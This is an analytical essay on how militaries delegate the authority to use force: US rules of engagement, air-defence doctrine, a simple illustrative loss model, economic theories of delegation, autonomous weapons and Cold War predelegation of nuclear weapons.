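# Delegating the decision to use force: standing rules, commanders on the scene and autonomous weapons

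## What standing rules delegate, and when delegation beats asking

Rules of engagement are orders that set out when, where and against whom armed forces may use force. Nearly every modern military issues them. They must comply with the law of armed conflict, which binds all sides, and they are often more restrictive than that law because governments also care about escalation, allies and opinion at home. Standing rules of engagement apply at all times, even in peacetime and without a special order. They cover, for example, what the captain of a warship on an ordinary patrol may do if an unknown aircraft turns towards the ship and its pilot does not answer the radio.

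The alternative to standing rules is central approval, under which units may use force only after a higher authority has agreed to that particular use. Most armed forces use both, and it is hard to decide when to require approval, because an officer who has to ask may lose the ship while waiting for an answer, but one who does not have to ask may shoot down an airliner. The same question now applies to autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further operator input once someone has activated them, because they too act on authority that somebody granted beforehand.

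### What the United States rules contain

The US standing rules are a useful example of what such orders delegate because their core text is public. General Richard Myers, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, signed the current version in June 2005, replacing editions of 1994 and 2000. The annexes on sea, air and land operations are secret, but the section on self-defence is public, and the US Army's legal school reprints it with a commentary in the chapter *Rules of Engagement* of its handbook for military lawyers.

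Self-defence comes before everything else in the text. A unit commander always keeps "the inherent right and obligation" to defend the unit and other US forces in the vicinity. The right remains in force when a superior tightens the rules for a mission, and a commander who holds fire too long has failed in the obligation. A unit commander may, however, restrict when individual members of the unit fire in their own defence.

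Either a hostile act or hostile intent triggers the right of self-defense. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other designated persons or property, including force that directly impedes the forces' mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of these. The definition of "imminent" is loose, presumably on purpose. People at any level may judge whether force is imminent, based on all the facts and circumstances known to the forces at the time, and imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous." So a pilot or a platoon leader may conclude that somebody is about to attack, and fire first. The rules delegate a judgement about another person's intentions, made on whatever evidence the on-scene commander (the officer in direct contact with the situation) has.

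When time and circumstances permit, forces should warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw. The response may exceed the attack in means and intensity, but its nature, duration and scope should not go beyond what a decisive response requires. The authority to respond lasts only while the hostile act or intent continues, but it includes pursuing an attacker who is still a threat.

Higher authorities keep other powers. Only the President or the Secretary of Defense may authorise US forces to defend designated foreign forces or foreign nationals. Only certain senior authorities may declare a force hostile. Once they do, US units may attack its members for belonging to it, without waiting for them to do anything, unless they are surrendering or are out of the fight through wounds or sickness. Particular weapons and tactics also need approval from the Secretary or a combatant commander,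 the four-star officer who runs operations in a region.

Outside those reserved matters, commanders abroad "may use any lawful weapon or tactic available for mission accomplishment" unless a superior has restricted it. The same 2005 instruction contains a second set of rules for support to civil authorities and for security duties inside the United States. Under those rules, commanders need the Secretary's consent to use any weapon or tactic that the rules do not already approve.

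A commander at any level may make rules approved by the Secretary stricter, but must then notify the Secretary through the chain of command. The drafters seem to have worried that excessive caution would spread unnoticed through the ranks. The annex on tailoring the rules is fairly explicit that good drafting and training should "avoid any hesitation" about whether and how to use force.

The standing rules gain detail as they pass down the chain of command. Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement* traces them to the regional command, then to the orders for a particular operation, and finally to a soldier's pocket card. Mark Martins, a retired general and military lawyer quoted in the article, counted as many as nine subordinate levels at which the rules undergo "amplification". The handbook *Rules of Engagement* gives a simple example, in which a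 task force commander receives rules that don't restrict artillery fire at targets nobody can observe, and adds a restriction before passing them on. The handbook also notes that a soldier in a crisis will have no time to read the card. The delegation therefore works only if the soldier has already practised the judgement, for instance at a mock roadblock where role players grow agitated and may eventually start shooting.

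Self-defence is the one authority that mission restrictions do not limit, so any use of force that counts as self-defence does not need central approval. Corn, a US Army lawyer, thought in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* (2016) that too much had come to count. He traced the self-defence rules to Cold War guidance for naval forces, which was built on the law governing when a state may resort to war. This makes some sense for a warship, because an attack on a navy ship is plausibly an attack on the nation. It makes much less sense for his other example, an infantry platoon guarding a food-distribution point against armed bandits. As the US government's view of anticipatory self-defence broadened, so did the platoon's authority, and in Iraq and Afghanistan the line between defending oneself and attacking a target became blurred. Corn proposed treating soldiers as agents of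 the state, whose superiors can limit their authority, and dropping the idea that each has a personal right that overrides orders.

### Authority in pieces: air defence

Air defenders often have very little time, so US doctrine divides the decision to fire into authorities that a headquarters can delegate separately. Under *JP 3-01*, the joint publication on countering air and missile threats, identification authority is the power to classify an unknown contact as, say, friendly or hostile. Commit authority is the power to prepare to engage, by sending a fighter to an intercept position or having a missile battery track the target. Engagement authority is the power to order the shot. The publication describes a joint force commander who delegates commit authority to the tactical level as a conflict progresses but keeps engagement authority, to prevent a lower command from escalating by accident.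 For the ground-based interceptors that defend the US homeland against ballistic missiles, the authority to fire originates with the President.

Weapons control status determines how freely people with engagement authority may fire. Wikipedia's *Weapons Tight* defines three levels. Under weapons hold, crews may fire only when under attack or on a formal order. Under weapons tight, they may fire only at targets confirmed as hostile. Under weapons free, they may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly.

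Switching between weapons tight and weapons free changes how a crew treats unknown contacts. Under tight, the crew may not fire on one until somebody shows that it is hostile, while under free the crew may fire unless somebody shows that it is friendly. A commander who changes the setting therefore shifts the burden of proof for every later contact without assessing any of them individually. Crews keep some discretion even under weapons hold, since U.S. Air Force doctrine treats self-defence as inherent in every weapon control procedure. It adds that self-defence "may or may not extend to defense of others", depending on separate instructions. A crew under weapons hold needs to know those instructions in case it sees a missile heading for the base next door.

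*JP 3-01* is unusually explicit that looser identification rules raise the risk of friendly fire. Positive identification relies on evidence such as visual recognition or transponder codes. Procedural identification relies on behaviour. Aircraft that keep to the agreed routes, heights and times count as friendly, and a crew may assume that one that breaks the rules is hostile. The procedural method is quicker but less reliable. Under *JP 3-01*, a commander facing many simultaneous attacks by aircraft and cruise missiles, possibly with weapons of mass destruction, may have to use it and accept the added risk to reduce the chance that a single attacker, or "leaker", gets through.

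### Between asking and acting

Central approval delegates the least. Command by negation delegates somewhat more, because the subordinate announces an intended action and proceeds unless a superior forbids it. The US Navy uses this in its task groups, where the officer in charge of air defence says what is about to happen and the group's commander can stop it. The two arrangements can involve the same two people and the same radio message, but if no reply comes, a subordinate who needs central approval must wait, while one under command by negation goes ahead.

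In predelegation, a superior grants authority before a crisis, for use if stated conditions are met, so the subordinate can act without a further message. American presidents did this with some nuclear weapons from the 1950s. The standing right of unit self-defence is a very broad form of predelegation that applies when there is a "hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent". Mission command is a doctrine for a wider class of decisions, in which superiors state the purpose and the limits and subordinates choose how to act. A brigade can use mission command for nearly everything it does and still need a general's approval for one kind of strike, so the doctrine can't be neatly ranked as the fullest form of delegation.

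In 2016, the coalition fighting the Islamic State group (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria moved slightly along this range. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* reported that the commander of US Central Command had previously had to decide the acceptable level of risk for any strike that could cause civilian casualties. After the change, the commander of the task force running the campaign or his deputy could decide. The coalition's spokesman, Colonel Steve Warren, called the step "incremental", and aircrew did still have to wait for a general. But the general was nearer to the fighting, and two officers could now decide instead of one. The Pentagon said that its standards for avoiding civilian casualties had not changed and that delegation made the force "faster and more agile". The gain in speed is easy to believe, but the claim about standards is harder to assess because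 "acceptable risk" is a judgement, and officers under different pressures may apply the same written standard differently.

More recent American guidance, signed in December 2025, lets commanders of military bases in the United States act against drones across a wider area. According to Smith (2026), in *DOW Task Force Issues Updated Counter-UAS Guidance for Homeland Installations*, it removed limits that had tied defensive action to the edge of the base. It also let the heads of the armed services' departments delegate to the service chiefs the choice of which sites the rules cover. The general in charge of the programme argued that an unauthorised drone is a surveillance threat before it crosses the fence. This is a slightly different form of judging hostile intent, in which the commander on the spot infers a drone's purpose from its flight path.

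### Three ways to go wrong

Arguments about delegation tend to stay unresolved because people have different failures in mind. Late action means that justified force comes too late or not at all. Mistaken engagement means that someone with authority to fire hits something nobody should have attacked. Unauthorised action means that someone exceeds their authority.

The public quarrel over American rules of engagement in 2025 and 2026 is mostly between people who worry that troops will act too late and people who worry that they will attack the wrong target. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told an assembly of generals and admirals at Quantico, Virginia, in September 2025 that he wanted no more "stupid rules of engagement", and he used the phrase again in a briefing on 2 March 2026 about the operation against Iran. He complains that the rules restrict soldiers too much. Human Rights Watch replied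 the same day that dismissing the rules in public can seem to minimise the legal limits that protect civilians, according to *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026). In June the admiral in charge of Central Command reminded his commanders of their duty to protect civilians, in a memo covered by Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026). His spokesman called the memo a general reminder, one of many. Both kinds of failure occur, and a rule that reduces one often increases the other. A commander who insists on positive identification will hit fewer friends but let more attackers through, and a weapons-free order has the opposite effect.

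Unauthorised action needs separate treatment. Corn's main example is First Lieutenant Michael Behenna, whom a court-martial convicted in 2009 of killing a detainee in Iraq. Behenna had left his authorised route, taken the man to a remote spot in the desert and interrogated him at gunpoint without permission. He claimed self-defence, saying that the detainee had thrown a piece of concrete and lunged for the pistol. The court-martial sentenced him to 25 years, which a superior officer later cut to 20, and the appeal court held that he had lost the right to self-defence by committing the assault. Thirty-seven retired generals and admirals then asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that no one in a combat zone should forfeit that right because their conduct was unauthorised. Better radar or a faster headquarters would not have helped, because nobody had misidentified anything and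 Behenna was unlikely to have sought approval for an interrogation he had no permission to hold.

So a measure has to suit the kind of failure it is meant to prevent. A requirement to ask stops unauthorised shots if a physical lock or a second person enforces it. It does little to prevent mistaken shots if the approving officer is looking at the same wrong radar track, and it delays every justified shot. Fear of being punished for mistakes can make people hesitate. Broadening the definition of hostile intent authorises some shots that would otherwise have been unauthorised, and those that turn out badly count as honest mistakes. This reduces the number of unauthorised actions without making the people who might be shot at any safer.

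A few measures can reduce both mistaken shots and missed attacks. At a checkpoint, soldiers can put out signs, barriers and tyre strips, use loudspeakers and lasers, and fire warning shots. *Rules of Engagement* treats these steps chiefly as a way to gather information, because seeing whether a driver slows down or accelerates helps soldiers judge the threat. The method takes space and time, and according to the handbook it is far harder to apply from a moving convoy or on a foot patrol.

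### A model with invented numbers

Simple arithmetic helps to show when asking is worth the wait. The following is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

A contact appears and is hostile with probability p. Failing to fire on a hostile contact does harm H, and firing on a harmless one does harm W. The local actor fails to fire on a hostile contact with probability m and fires on a harmless one with probability f. The centre makes these errors less often, at rates M and F, because it has more information and more experienced people. But with probability q its answer comes too late, and then nobody fires.

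Local loss = p·m·H + (1−p)·f·W

Central loss = p·[q + (1−q)·M]·H + (1−p)·(1−q)·F·W

If p = 0.1, H = 100, W = 300, m = 0.05, f = 0.02, M = 0.02 and F = 0.005, then one contact in ten is hostile and a wrongful shot is three times as bad as a missed attack. The local loss is 5.9, made up of 0.5 from missed attacks and 5.4 from wrongful shots. If the centre is late one time in ten (q = 0.1), its loss is about 2.4, and asking is clearly better. If it is late nine times in ten, its loss is about 9.2, nearly all of it from attacks that nobody stopped. The local and central losses are equal near q = 0.51, so with these numbers asking is still better when the centre is late almost half the time.

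If real attacks are rarer, with p = 0.01, and the centre is still late nine times in ten, asking is again better than acting, at about 1.05 against 5.99. The rarity of real attacks therefore matters as much as speed. With q fixed at 0.9, acting is better only when more than about 6.4 per cent of contacts are hostile.

In that last case, asking does better than acting locally because the centre is slow. A late answer means no shot, and at p = 0.01 almost no shot is worth taking. The centre's judgement contributes nothing to the result, and a unit that never fired would lose exactly 1.0, slightly less than the unit that asks. If that is the real situation, an order to hold fire would be simpler. The result also depends on H, the loss from a missed attack. If a missed attack means losing a ship with its crew and H is more than about 680, acting locally is again better than asking, even with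 only one contact in a hundred hostile.

Command by negation fits the same scheme, assuming that a superior who answers in time decides and that the local decision stands otherwise.

| Hostile contacts (p) | Late answers (q) | Act locally | Ask first | Act unless forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 5.9 | 9.2 | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 5.99 | 1.05 | 5.5 |

When one contact in ten is hostile, command by negation works better than both alternatives, whether the centre is fast or slow. When attacks are rare and the centre is slow, it works poorly, because the local actor's wrongful shots go ahead unless the centre objects in time. A navy in a shooting war and a peacetime patrol among airliners could reasonably want opposite defaults.

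Better local judgement can remove much of the need to ask. Suppose training or better sensors cut the local rate of wrongful shots to 0.005, the same as the centre's, and nothing else changes. With p = 0.1, the local loss drops to 1.85, and asking is then worthwhile only if the centre is late less than about 4 per cent of the time.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the local actor and the centre want the same thing and differ only in skill and speed. Economists who study delegation mostly assume instead that the person with the information has somewhat different aims. A captain, for example, may well care more about the ship than the government does.

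Wouter Dessein, in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), asked when a principal should let a better-informed but biased agent decide, and when the principal should ask for a report and decide alone. In a standard case, the right response is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the agent knows it. The agent always wants to go further than the principal would, by an amount b, and the principal's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen response and the right one. If the agent decides, that loss is b². If the principal asks for a report, the agent has a reason to exaggerate and the principal discounts for it, so the report can convey only coarse information. With b = 0.1, the most informative report possible amounts to "low" or "high", and the principal's expected loss is 1/48 + b², or about 0.031, compared with 0.01 from delegating.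 Delegation remains better for the principal until b reaches about 0.29, and by then the agent's reports carry no information.

Asking can therefore degrade the information the centre needs to answer. Dessein concluded that delegation is better unless the conflict of aims is large compared with the principal's uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme, which is hard to square with how well command by negation does in the table. How much of this applies to armed forces is debatable. The agent in his model can slant a report without penalty, whereas an officer who does so risks a court-martial, and headquarters may be able to check the report against its own radar picture. Where neither safeguard exists, his result is a reason to doubt that asking is the safe choice.

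Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), distinguished the right to decide from effective control over the decision. A superior who holds the right but lacks the information will usually go along with what the subordinate recommends, so real authority passes to the subordinate. This bears on the weakest assumption in the model, that the centre has lower error rates. If the duty officer at headquarters knows only what the ship has just reported over the radio, then M equals m and F equals f. With one contact in ten hostile, the loss from asking is then 5.9 plus 4.1 times q. Asking is never better than acting locally, and any delay makes it worse. Aghion and Tirole also argued that subordinates have more reason to find things out when they expect to have the last word than when they expect a superior to overrule them.

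The model has no term for unauthorised action, which the political scientist Peter Feaver addressed in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) and related work. Writing mainly about nuclear weapons, he described leaders who want a weapon always to work when they order its use and never to work otherwise. Assertive control, in which political leaders hold the locks and approvals, favours "never", while delegative control, which leaves the matter largely to the military, favours "always". He argued that a state's preference depends on how little warning it expects to have and how far its leaders trust their officers. Such trust is hard to quantify, and a government that distrusts its own officers may choose central approval even where weighing speed and error favours delegation.

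The model also assumes that the enemy does not adapt to the rules. An opponent who learns them will exploit them, either by staying just short of what counts as hostile intent or by flooding a defence with harmless contacts until crews stop reacting or start shooting at everything. The value of p also changes, because a force that fires readily gives nervous neighbours a reason to fire first.

### Do better links pull decisions up or push them down?

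Every improvement in communications lowers q, and live video may also lower the centre's error rates. In the model, both changes favour asking, and many commanders in military history have used better communications to control decisions from the centre. *Tactical Generals* (2009), by P. W. Singer, describes senior officers using drone video to run individual strikes from far away, down to the choice of bomb. Martin van Creveld had earlier drawn on a longer historical record to argue for delegation in *Command in War* (1985). He argued that commanders at the top who get more information demand still more, and that the armies that coped best with uncertainty gave their subordinates wide latitude.

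Evidence from business suggests that two kinds of technology are linked to delegation in different ways. Nicholas Bloom, Luis Garicano, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen (2014) studied manufacturers in the United States and Europe. They found that tools that help people work things out for themselves, such as design and planning software, were associated with more autonomy for workers and plant managers. Tools that make it easier to contact a superior, such as company networks, were associated with less. The parallel with military force is loose, because factories have no enemy jamming their networks, but the distinction carries over reasonably well. A satellite link makes it easier for a commander to consult headquarters, while software that distinguishes a drone from a light aircraft helps a missile crew decide for itself.

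AI can move authority in either direction. A headquarters could use it to sift reports and answer faster, which pulls authority up, while on the scene it could lower local error rates, which removes much of the reason to ask. The argument for delegating to the machine itself usually rests on speed, because if the attack is over before any human can answer, q is close to 1 and requiring central approval amounts to deciding not to fire. *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* ("The Pentagon will trust AI to choose targets for strikes in future wars"), from the Russian outlet Life.ru, quotes a US military document as saying that the pace of future combat and rivals' progress in AI may require US forces to begin using fully autonomous systems. The quotation is second-hand, so its exact wording deserves caution, and the article also cites a Pentagon official who insists that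 no system now in use selects and strikes targets by itself. Errors matter as well as speed. *JP 3-01* notes that automatic identification in ships and missile batteries saves work and time but can also lead crews to fire on friends or civilians, or to spare an enemy. Delegating to a fast machine is a bad choice if its f is high and most contacts are harmless.

Communications links may not survive a war. The US Air Force plans to scatter its aircraft among many small bases in a major war, and *No Base Is Safe*, an essay from its Air University, argues that doctrine still does not settle who commands the short-range defences at those bases and that authority should be clearly delegated to commanders on the scene. If jamming or missile strikes cut the bases off, officers there will in effect hold that authority anyway, even though they may have spent their peacetime careers asking for permission.

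Autonomous weapons can centralize the decision to use force even though they seem to delegate it as far down as possible, and neither side of this dispute has fully accounted for that. A weapon that picks its own target applies criteria that somebody chose earlier, perhaps months before and far from the fighting, and it applies them identically in every unit that has it. The officer on the scene may end up with less say than under the old radio link, and an error in the criteria will affect all those units at once.

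## Advance authority to use nuclear weapons

American presidents have reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons to themselves since the 1940s, except that for much of the Cold War, starting in 1956, they secretly gave senior commanders written authority to use them in certain emergencies without a further order. Much of the text of this predelegation is now public, although censors have cut many passages.

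President Harry Truman at first kept control of nuclear weapons by keeping them out of the armed forces' hands. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, his defence secretary and the civilian heads of the army and air force asked him to transfer the weapons to them. Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, quotes a diary account in which Truman replies that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" and must be treated differently from rifles and cannon. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept custody, so an officer who wanted to use a bomb would have had to get it from another agency first. This is about as strict as central approval can be, but it became harder to sustain as the stockpile grew and the weapons moved to ships and overseas bases.

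### Always and never

The two aims that Peter Feaver described, that nuclear weapons always work on order and never otherwise, conflict with each other. When "always" fails, action comes late. "Never" can fail because of a technical accident, a commander who exceeds his authority, or a commander who has the authority but misreads what is happening. Storing warheads centrally makes all three less likely, but makes it more likely that the weapons will be in the wrong place when a president orders their use.

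President Dwight Eisenhower and his advisers debated a plan to disperse nuclear weapons on 19 December 1958, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. Eisenhower felt that control over the weapons was slipping as they spread to more bases. General Nathan Twining, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed that dispersal reduced control, but said that weapons not already at hand might not arrive in time. Eisenhower approved the plan at the same meeting.

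The hardest case for "always" was a surprise attack that killed the president or cut him off. Under strict central approval, nobody could then have ordered retaliation, and a Soviet planner who knew this would have had good reason to hit Washington first. In the earlier model, q, the chance that the centre answers too late, would have been 1. *Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Smith and Bowie, 1957), a State Department memorandum, advised Secretary of State John Foster Dulles to accept advance authority for the head of Strategic Air Command, the bomber and missile force, in case a nuclear attack cut communications with the president. Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955 and stroke in 1957 made the problem less abstract.

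It is less clear what retaliation by a surviving commander would have achieved. It might have destroyed some Soviet forces that had not yet attacked, but it could not have brought back the cities already lost. Most of the benefit had to come before any attack, from Soviet leaders believing that killing the president would not prevent retaliation. Yet Eisenhower kept the arrangement secret, partly because Dulles feared that allied governments would hear of it and restrict American weapons on their soil, or try to expel American forces. Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. The deterrent effect therefore depended on Soviet planners guessing that something of the kind existed, which they may well have done, but the United States ran the risk of a mistaken launch every day whether they guessed or not.

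### Air defence first

The argument for delegation was much stronger in air defence. The US Air Force planned to shoot down Soviet bombers with nuclear-armed rockets and missiles, since even a small warhead could destroy an aircraft without hitting it. Fighter crews and missile batteries would have had only minutes to stop a bomber before it reached a city.

Eisenhower approved the first authorisation, for air defence over the United States and its coastal identification zones, on 18 April 1956, according to *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a 1958 analysis by the executive secretary of the National Security Council. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* gives the date as 19 April and shows that detailed instructions for interceptors followed only in December. That delay probably explains why the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence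 That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) dates the decision to late 1956.

Eisenhower believed that the decision to use a nuclear weapon was much less serious when the weapon would hit only military forces. A mistaken shot could still have set off a nuclear explosion over North America and destroyed a friendly aircraft. But it would not have struck Soviet territory, so Moscow would have had less reason to attack in response.

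### The instructions to senior commanders

On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower signed a broader authorisation. It added defence against attack from the sea, defence of American forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. It took effect only after the Defense Department had written detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and Eisenhower had approved them, which took more than two years.

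The final instructions named a few "Authorizing Commanders", including the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command. The Secretary of Defense could also order retaliation if nobody could reach the president or his successors after a nuclear attack on the United States, according to the National Security Archive (2001). The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* states that commanders could act when the urgency of the situation "clearly does not permit a specific decision" by the president or someone acting for him. They had to ensure they did not assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", and it lapsed as soon as they could communicate with the president again.

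An attack also had to be under way, and the drafters struggled to define one. Lay's analysis quotes a draft that defined an attack as a major assault posing an immediate and vital threat to the United States or to major American forces. One of the draft's examples was a single submarine trying to enter a major American port submerged, which Lay supposed the drafters took as sufficient evidence of hostile intent. He also objected to a clause that let commanders assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack belonged to the Soviet bloc or China, because fighting in the Middle East might bring some other country's forces into contact with American ones. In the approved version, an attack on forces abroad counted only if it was against "major" forces and the attacker evidently meant to put them out of action. A commander on the scene with nuclear weapons at his disposal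 had to judge another side's intentions, as commanders do under the modern rules on self-defence.

The advance authority also covered responses to non-nuclear attacks, as Gordon Gray, Eisenhower's national security adviser, confirmed when the president asked in December 1958. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr 2001) gives the example of Warsaw Pact armies overrunning American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons. The American commander in Europe could then have been the first to use a nuclear weapon in the war. NATO planning at the time also assumed early nuclear use in a major battle in Central Europe.

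Eisenhower worried most about the size of the response. In December he asked whether, if an enemy submarine put two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, the commander would suddenly decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of his force. He also cited the 1937 sinking of the *Panay*, an American gunboat, by Japanese aircraft in China as the kind of incident he did not want anyone to turn into a major war. His officials replied that the paper before him stated only principles and that each commander would get separate instructions. He kept the paper to study it further.

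This process produced several limits. A February 1957 draft, described by Wellerstein (2020) in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, ruled out nuclear weapons against minor attacks or in defence of minor forces. It limited any use to the necessary size and number of weapons and the necessary military targets, and required an immediate report to the president. Censors have blacked out the corresponding part of the Atlantic instructions, but the surviving openings of its three clauses ("you may expend", "you may not expend", "any expenditure") fit the draft quite well. When defending forces abroad, commanders could pursue an attacker into other territory, but not into the Soviet Union unless the United States itself was under attack.

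The clearest summary of the rules is *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, written in September 1964 by McGeorge Bundy, President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser. The rules then in force were essentially Eisenhower's. The table is based on Bundy's memorandum.

| Emergency | Must the commander try to reach the president? | Permitted targets |
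|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US through air or space | Not if the delay would let the attack through | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | Not if the delay would let the attack through | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the US that has already happened | Yes, with every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Yes, with every effort consistent with preserving his command | The attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

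Commanders had the most freedom in the two defensive cases, where a nuclear weapon might have stopped the attack. In the other two, they had to try to contact the president first.

Eisenhower insisted that a commander had to know as a fact that the United States had been attacked. The Atlantic instructions were looser. They required the commander to prepare every possible means of communication with the United States in advance and to try them all, but once he had established that communications were impossible, he could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States". Other checks may have applied, as whole pages of the document remain secret.

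Suppose, for illustration, that all links to Washington failed together by accident once in ten years, and that the chance of an attack that destroyed them all was one in a thousand per year. A commander who heard nothing should then have thought an accident a hundred times more likely than an attack. If a crisis raised the chance of an attack to one in ten per year, the odds would have been even. Retaliating on even odds would be far too risky, and a commander would need separate evidence of nuclear explosions to improve those odds. As a partial safeguard, the Atlantic instructions required the commander to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets, but he could not recall ballistic missiles.

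### How far down the authority went

Eisenhower wanted to keep the authority to use nuclear weapons near the top of the chain of command. The May 1957 authorisation allowed delegation, where necessary, down to the commanders of numbered field armies, fleets and air forces. In June 1958 he said that giving the authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", though he conceded that the need for speed might require more delegation. By December 1958 he seems to have wanted tighter limits. The National Security Archive, commenting on a fuller version of the record of that month's meeting, reports that he did not want even the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe to have the authority without his specific approval.

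The best-known evidence that the delegation went further comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. In 1959 and 1960 he was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute working largely for the US Air Force, and he toured command posts across the Pacific to study nuclear command and control for Admiral Harry Felt, the American commander in the region. Ellsberg (2009) writes in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* that Felt had authorized subordinates to use his emergency authority if they lost contact with him. In an interview republished by Naked Capitalism (2017), Ellsberg said that the authority had gone to the Seventh Fleet and various commanders, who had delegated it further. He also recalled that communications failed about once a day between Washington and Hawaii, and as often between Hawaii and the western Pacific. If so,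 one of the conditions for using the authority was met about once a day, and safety depended on officers correctly judging whether the other conditions were met.

*Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*, a 1977 press report in Papers Past, gives an early version of the story. In it, Ellsberg describes a major at Kunsan, South Korea, who in 1960 had 12 aircraft, each carrying a 1.1-megaton bomb, with targets in the Soviet Union and China. The major "felt he could order these planes into action". A superior may have given him that authority, or he may have worked out for himself what he would do if the radio went dead. If he was wrong about his authority, a launch would have been unauthorised, but the result would have been the same.

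The account has some solid support. Ellsberg had access to the people concerned, and he described Eisenhower's delegation to the Pacific commander two decades before the government released documents showing that the president had delegated authority to senior commanders. But the released instructions do not show Felt passing that authority on. Ellsberg also dates the delegation to 1958, although Eisenhower was still withholding his approval in late December of that year. In January 1961 Bundy warned President John F. Kennedy that a "subordinate commander" who could not reach the president might start a nuclear war, but he may have been repeating what Ellsberg told him, since Ellsberg says he briefed Bundy on the subject that month.

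Felt's alleged delegation to the Seventh Fleet might even have been within the 1957 limit, because the Seventh was a numbered fleet. Giving authority to a major would have far exceeded that limit. The admiral's alleged delegation is therefore plausible, but the claim that officers several ranks below him held such authority rests mainly on one well-placed witness. Later documents do confirm a more orderly way of passing authority down. Instructions from 1968 specified who would take over a senior commander's "personal authority" if he was unavailable.

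### Coded locks

A rule about who may use a weapon does little to stop an officer who has the weapon and believes the rule allows him to fire. In late 1960, members of Congress and scientists toured NATO bases in Europe that held American nuclear weapons. According to Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013), one of the scientists, Harold Agnew, found allied aircraft on alert, carrying American bombs and guarded by a single young American soldier. Agnew later pressed for a lock on the bombs.

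The result was the permissive action link, a coded switch that keeps a weapon from arming until somebody enters the right code. The crew has the weapon but not the code, which a higher headquarters sends with the order to fire. In June 1962, Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons assigned to NATO. The first ones were fairly simple, but later versions used longer codes and disabled the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

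The locks eased the conflict that Twining had described. Before them, a government that wanted firm control had to keep its warheads in guarded stores, perhaps hours from the aircraft that would carry them. With the locks, it could keep the warheads next to the aircraft and send a short message to unlock them in an emergency. But if an attack destroyed the headquarters that held the codes, the weapons at the front would be useless, so a president who wanted retaliation to remain possible after his death had to make sure that surviving commanders also had the codes. The locks could stop an officer without the codes, such as the major at Kunsan, but they could not stop those commanders from misusing their authority.

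The armed forces did not adopt these locks everywhere. American missile submarines had none throughout the Cold War and relied instead on requiring several officers to act together. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and scholar of nuclear command, claimed in 2004 that the air force had set the launch codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977 so that the codes could not delay a launch. The air force has denied ever using such a code. If Blair was right, officers left the locks in place but defeated their purpose, because they cared more about being able to launch when ordered than about preventing unauthorized launches.

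### How long predelegation lasted

Kennedy learned of the arrangement on 19 January 1961, the day before he took office, when General Andrew Goodpaster showed him the book of advance authorisations from the president's emergency satchel. He left the arrangement in place despite Bundy's warning, so it was still in force during the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. In the second crisis, Moscow had to make a similar decision about its own nuclear weapons in Cuba.

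Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had turned against predelegation by January 1963. He feared that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and thought that only the president should decide how to respond to an apparent nuclear attack. In March 1964 he nevertheless recommended that Johnson approve an updated version, and Johnson did. That September, Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate, raised the subject. Johnson answered in a speech that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Bundy told him privately that this was inaccurate and suggested a correction, which Johnson never made.

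Notes of a meeting in October 1968 show another flaw in the orders. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) reports that the standing instructions, by then code-named Furtherance, called for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. This applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and regardless of which country was responsible. Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor, told Johnson, "This was dangerous." The new instructions allowed a limited response against the country responsible and called for conventional weapons in response to a conventional attack. The Joint Chiefs all agreed, and Johnson approved the change the next day.

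This is hard to reconcile with Bundy's 1964 summary, in which an assault on forces abroad did not permit an attack on the Soviet Union. Burr leaves open which war plan Johnson's advisers were discussing. Whichever plan they meant, the reform left the authority with the same commanders but changed what they could do with it. McNamara's imagined commander might still have mistaken an accident for a war, but he could have ordered a smaller response than the destruction of two countries.

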